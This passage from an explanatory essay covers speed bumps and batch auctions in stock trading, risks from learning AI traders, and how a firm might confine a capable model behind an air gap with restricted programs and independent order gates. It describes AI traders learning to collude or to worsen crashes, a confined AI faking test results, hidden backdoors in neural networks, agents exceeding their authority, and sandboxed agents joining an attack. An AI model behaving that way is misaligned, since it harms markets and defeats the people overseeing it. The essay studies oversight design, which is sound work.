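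A pause also has to be long enough for the person or program that needs it. A fast trading program can recalculate in five seconds, but a person can barely read an alert in that time. TradingAgents, the language-model system that took over four minutes to reach a decision, could make only one during a five-minute halt.

### Reducing the reward for speed

A delay that is the same for everyone doesn't change who wins, so a firm would still gain as much by buying a faster link. IEX, a US exchange since 2016, slows incoming orders and outgoing messages by 350 microseconds, partly by sending them through a long coil of optical fibre. This equal delay is useful because IEX doesn't apply it to the price data it receives from other exchanges. That matters for *pegged* orders, whose price IEX automatically moves with the wider market.

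Suppose a pension fund has a pegged order on IEX to sell at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices elsewhere, currently $500.00. News then raises the midpoint to $500.10. A fast trader tries to buy at the old price, but IEX delays its order by 350 microseconds. In that time IEX receives the new prices and moves the fund's order to $500.10, so the fast trader can no longer buy at $500.00.

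A market maker with an ordinary fixed offer at $500.01 gets no such help. IEX delays its request to cancel as long as it delays the order to buy from it, so the faster one still wins. In 2020 IEX introduced another type of order, which automatically moves to a less aggressive price when IEX's formula predicts that the market is about to move. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged the SEC's approval of this order type in court and lost in 2022.

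IEX still handles only a few per cent of US share trading. NYSE American copied its delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later. In 2015, Canada's Alpha exchange introduced a delay that slowed most traders but that some market makers could avoid. Researchers found that those market makers benefited, while trading became more expensive elsewhere in Canada. In 2020, the SEC rejected another US exchange's proposal to delay only orders that accept existing quotes, partly because the exchange had not shown that treating traders unequally was fair.

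Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at one price. If A and B both notice the stale offer at $500.01, their orders land in the same batch, and they have to outbid each other instead of racing. Their bids push the price towards the share's true value of $500.10, so the market maker loses little and neither A nor B gains much.

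A small lead matters only if the news arrives just before a batch closes. If a firm is d faster than its rivals and each batch lasts T, its lead matters for this share of news:

d ÷ T

If batches last a tenth of a second, a lead of 46 microseconds, the median margin in London, matters about once in 2,200 times. Batches also reduce the disadvantage of running safety checks. In ordinary trading, a firm whose classifier takes 50 milliseconds would lose nearly every race. With tenth-of-a-second batches, its order would get into the same batch as its rivals' about half the time, and with one-second batches, 95% of the time. A 30-second human review would still be too slow.

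The economists Eric Aldrich and Kristian López Vargas found that batch auctions in laboratory markets led participants to spend less on speed and lowered trading costs. Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches for years, then switched to continuous trading in March 2020. The pandemic was disrupting markets at the time, so the effects of the switch are hard to isolate. Some European exchanges now run short auctions alongside normal trading, but these grew mainly after the EU restricted another way to trade without showing orders in advance.

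Exchanges also have little reason to adopt batches, because they sell co-location and fast data. Regulation creates some of the demand for speed too. A US rule forbids exchanges from trading at a worse price than one displayed elsewhere, so traders need to know prices in several places at once. A-Team Insight reports that the SEC proposed repealing this rule in 2026. Repeal could make fast links between exchanges less valuable, but it would give brokers less reason to send orders to a small exchange like IEX when it has the best price.

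Checks and halts have spread much further than rules that make speed less valuable, such as batch auctions. This is because checks cost fast firms little and protect them from their own mistakes, while batch auctions would take away much of the money that firms make from speed and that exchanges make from selling it.

### Trading programs that learn

The limits so far apply to programs whose rules people wrote. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, describes a possible future with "deep trading agents", neural networks that would choose and carry out their own strategies. At the time, a Dutch regulator had recently found that trading firms used machine learning widely but mostly in simple forms, not neural networks.

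Hall imagines two such agents. One, "Val," estimates what an asset is worth and trades when the price differs. It might fail when conditions change, or switch from buying to selling after a tiny change in prices, because neural networks can react unpredictably to small changes in their input. If many firms trained similar agents on similar data, the agents might all sell at once. A position limit would cap each firm's loss, but twenty firms selling together within their limits could still cause a crash.

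"Flo" predicts what other traders will do. It could learn that it earns most when markets are unstable, and then act to make a shock worse. It might also learn to cooperate with similar agents without being told to. Hall cites a simulation by Dou and colleagues in which AI traders with no instruction to collude learned that collusion was profitable, and earned profits almost as high as a cartel's.

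A pre-trade check would probably miss both kinds of behaviour, because each order could have a normal price and size. The harm would come from the pattern of orders over time, or from several firms' orders together. The same is true of spoofing, in which traders mislead others by placing orders they intend to cancel. *The Financial World of AI* (Davey, 2017) reports that the computer scientist Michael Wellman and his team reproduced spoofing in simulated markets to learn how to detect it. Wellman thought that government agencies were "really outgunned" in technology.

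Hall wants firms to give these agents strict stop limits and human supervision with a kill switch, and to hold managers responsible for what their agents do. Firms could also train an agent on the regulator's rule book, but they would then have to test whether it had learned to follow the rules or only to avoid getting caught. Researchers face the same problem when a confined AI might fake its test results.

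In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI models might learn to profit from market stress and act to make it more likely. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA told US brokers that AI agents might exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and suggested human checkpoints and restrictions on what agents can do. In a 2025 review of trading controls, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found weaknesses in some firms' testing and surveillance. None of these statements set a new limit on AI traders, but existing checks and halts apply to their orders as they do to anyone's.

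General AI agents are gaining direct access to markets. A-Team Insight reports on a platform from the broker Axiory that lets AI agents trade contracts that track the prices of many kinds of assets. The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI models to outside tools.

### Keeping the capable model offline

Hall suggests a less dangerous arrangement, which he understood to be in use already: a firm uses deep learning to research trading signals, then puts them into simpler and more predictable programs. The trading firm in our example could take this further and confine the capable model completely:

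1. The model studies stored data behind an air gap and writes a small trading program.
2. The model has to write in a restricted language that allows arithmetic on prices but no network requests, no endless loops and no changes to the program itself.
3. Software checks that the program follows these restrictions, and people read it and test it on past data that the model has not seen.
4. The firm runs the program in the live market with small amounts of money. A separate gate, which the model did not write, limits its orders.
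5. Staff bring the results back to the model before it writes the next version.

The restrictions make inspection much easier. Alfonseca and colleagues' proof concerned programs in general, but every program in this language always finishes. Suppose the model's program multiplies twenty recent price measurements by fixed weights and adds the results to decide what to buy. A reviewer can read all twenty weights and see how the program would react to a sudden fall in price.

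The firm would learn much less from inspection if the model handed over a neural network with a million weights. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains such a network can hide a "backdoor" in it that practical tests can't find. The network behaves normally until it receives a particular kind of input. A capable model might also be able to hide a backdoor, so the firm would have to rely mostly on its gate, whose limits apply whatever the program contains.

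A firm can review a new trading program without losing much of the program's usefulness. The former high-frequency trader's models lost half their usefulness in three to six months. At that rate, a program would lose about 3–5% of its usefulness during a week's review, and it would still trade in microseconds once the firm approved it.

The review would put the firm at a greater disadvantage when markets change suddenly. A rival whose model learned from live trading could adapt within minutes, while the firm's program still relied on last week's assumptions. Hall warns that models that learn continuously may overreact to new information or lose what they learned earlier. The firm would be most tempted to skip the review on a turbulent day, when an unreviewed program could also do the most harm.

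A simple program can still carry out a harmful strategy. If the model has learned that crashes are profitable, it might write a program that sells after every sharp fall. Reviewers could read every line and see only an ordinary bet that prices will keep falling. To find the problem, they would have to simulate a market in which many traders used the program, or watch what happened when the firm ran it.

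### Beyond buying and selling

The offline design works for trading because the final program has a narrow job and trading orders are easy to check. An order consists mainly of an asset, a price, a quantity and whether to buy or sell. If a firm buys shares without borrowing, it can't lose more than it pays for them. But a firm that sells borrowed shares has to buy them back later, at a price with no upper limit, so its gate has to keep monitoring the trade after the order has gone out.

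Most of what people want from general AI is harder to check.

| What the AI does | What a program can check beforehand | What it may miss | Chance of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys shares | Price, size and total spending | A harmful pattern across many orders | Exchanges sometimes cancel clearly mistaken trades |
| Makes a bank payment | Amount and recipient | A fraudulent reason for the payment | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly |
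| Sends an email | Recipient, number and length | A leaked secret or a persuasive lie | Almost none once someone reads it |
| Writes software | Whether it passes tests and avoids banned functions | A hidden fault that appears later | Depends on what the software has done |
| Gives advice | Length and banned topics | Bad reasoning that people believe | Depends on whether they have acted |

AI developers can apply some lessons from trading. At the last point before an action leaves, they can put a check that blocks automatically and that the AI can't control. They can also limit the total effect of all their agents, as Rule 15c3-5 does by applying a financial limit to everything a customer does, however many programs the customer runs. OpenAI confined each agent in its own sandbox, but hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. A cap on their combined network traffic might have slowed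 them, though it would not have distinguished harmful messages from harmless ones.

Trading halts are harder to copy for AI systems. A stock exchange can pause everyone who trades on it, but nobody has similar central control over software or advice. A cloud company could suspend the agents on its own computers, and a developer could suspend its own model, but agents elsewhere would keep running. Suspending one widely used model would also stop harmless work in hospitals and businesses that depend on it.

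Developers can sometimes make a broad task narrow enough to check. For example, a shop that wants an AI to handle refunds can give it a form with two fields, an order number and an amount, instead of letting it write to the bank. A program can confirm that the customer paid at least that much and hasn't already received a refund, and can cap the day's total. If the shop then adds a box for the AI to explain unusual cases to a manager, the AI can again send almost any message, and it might persuade the manager, who is now a gatekeeper.
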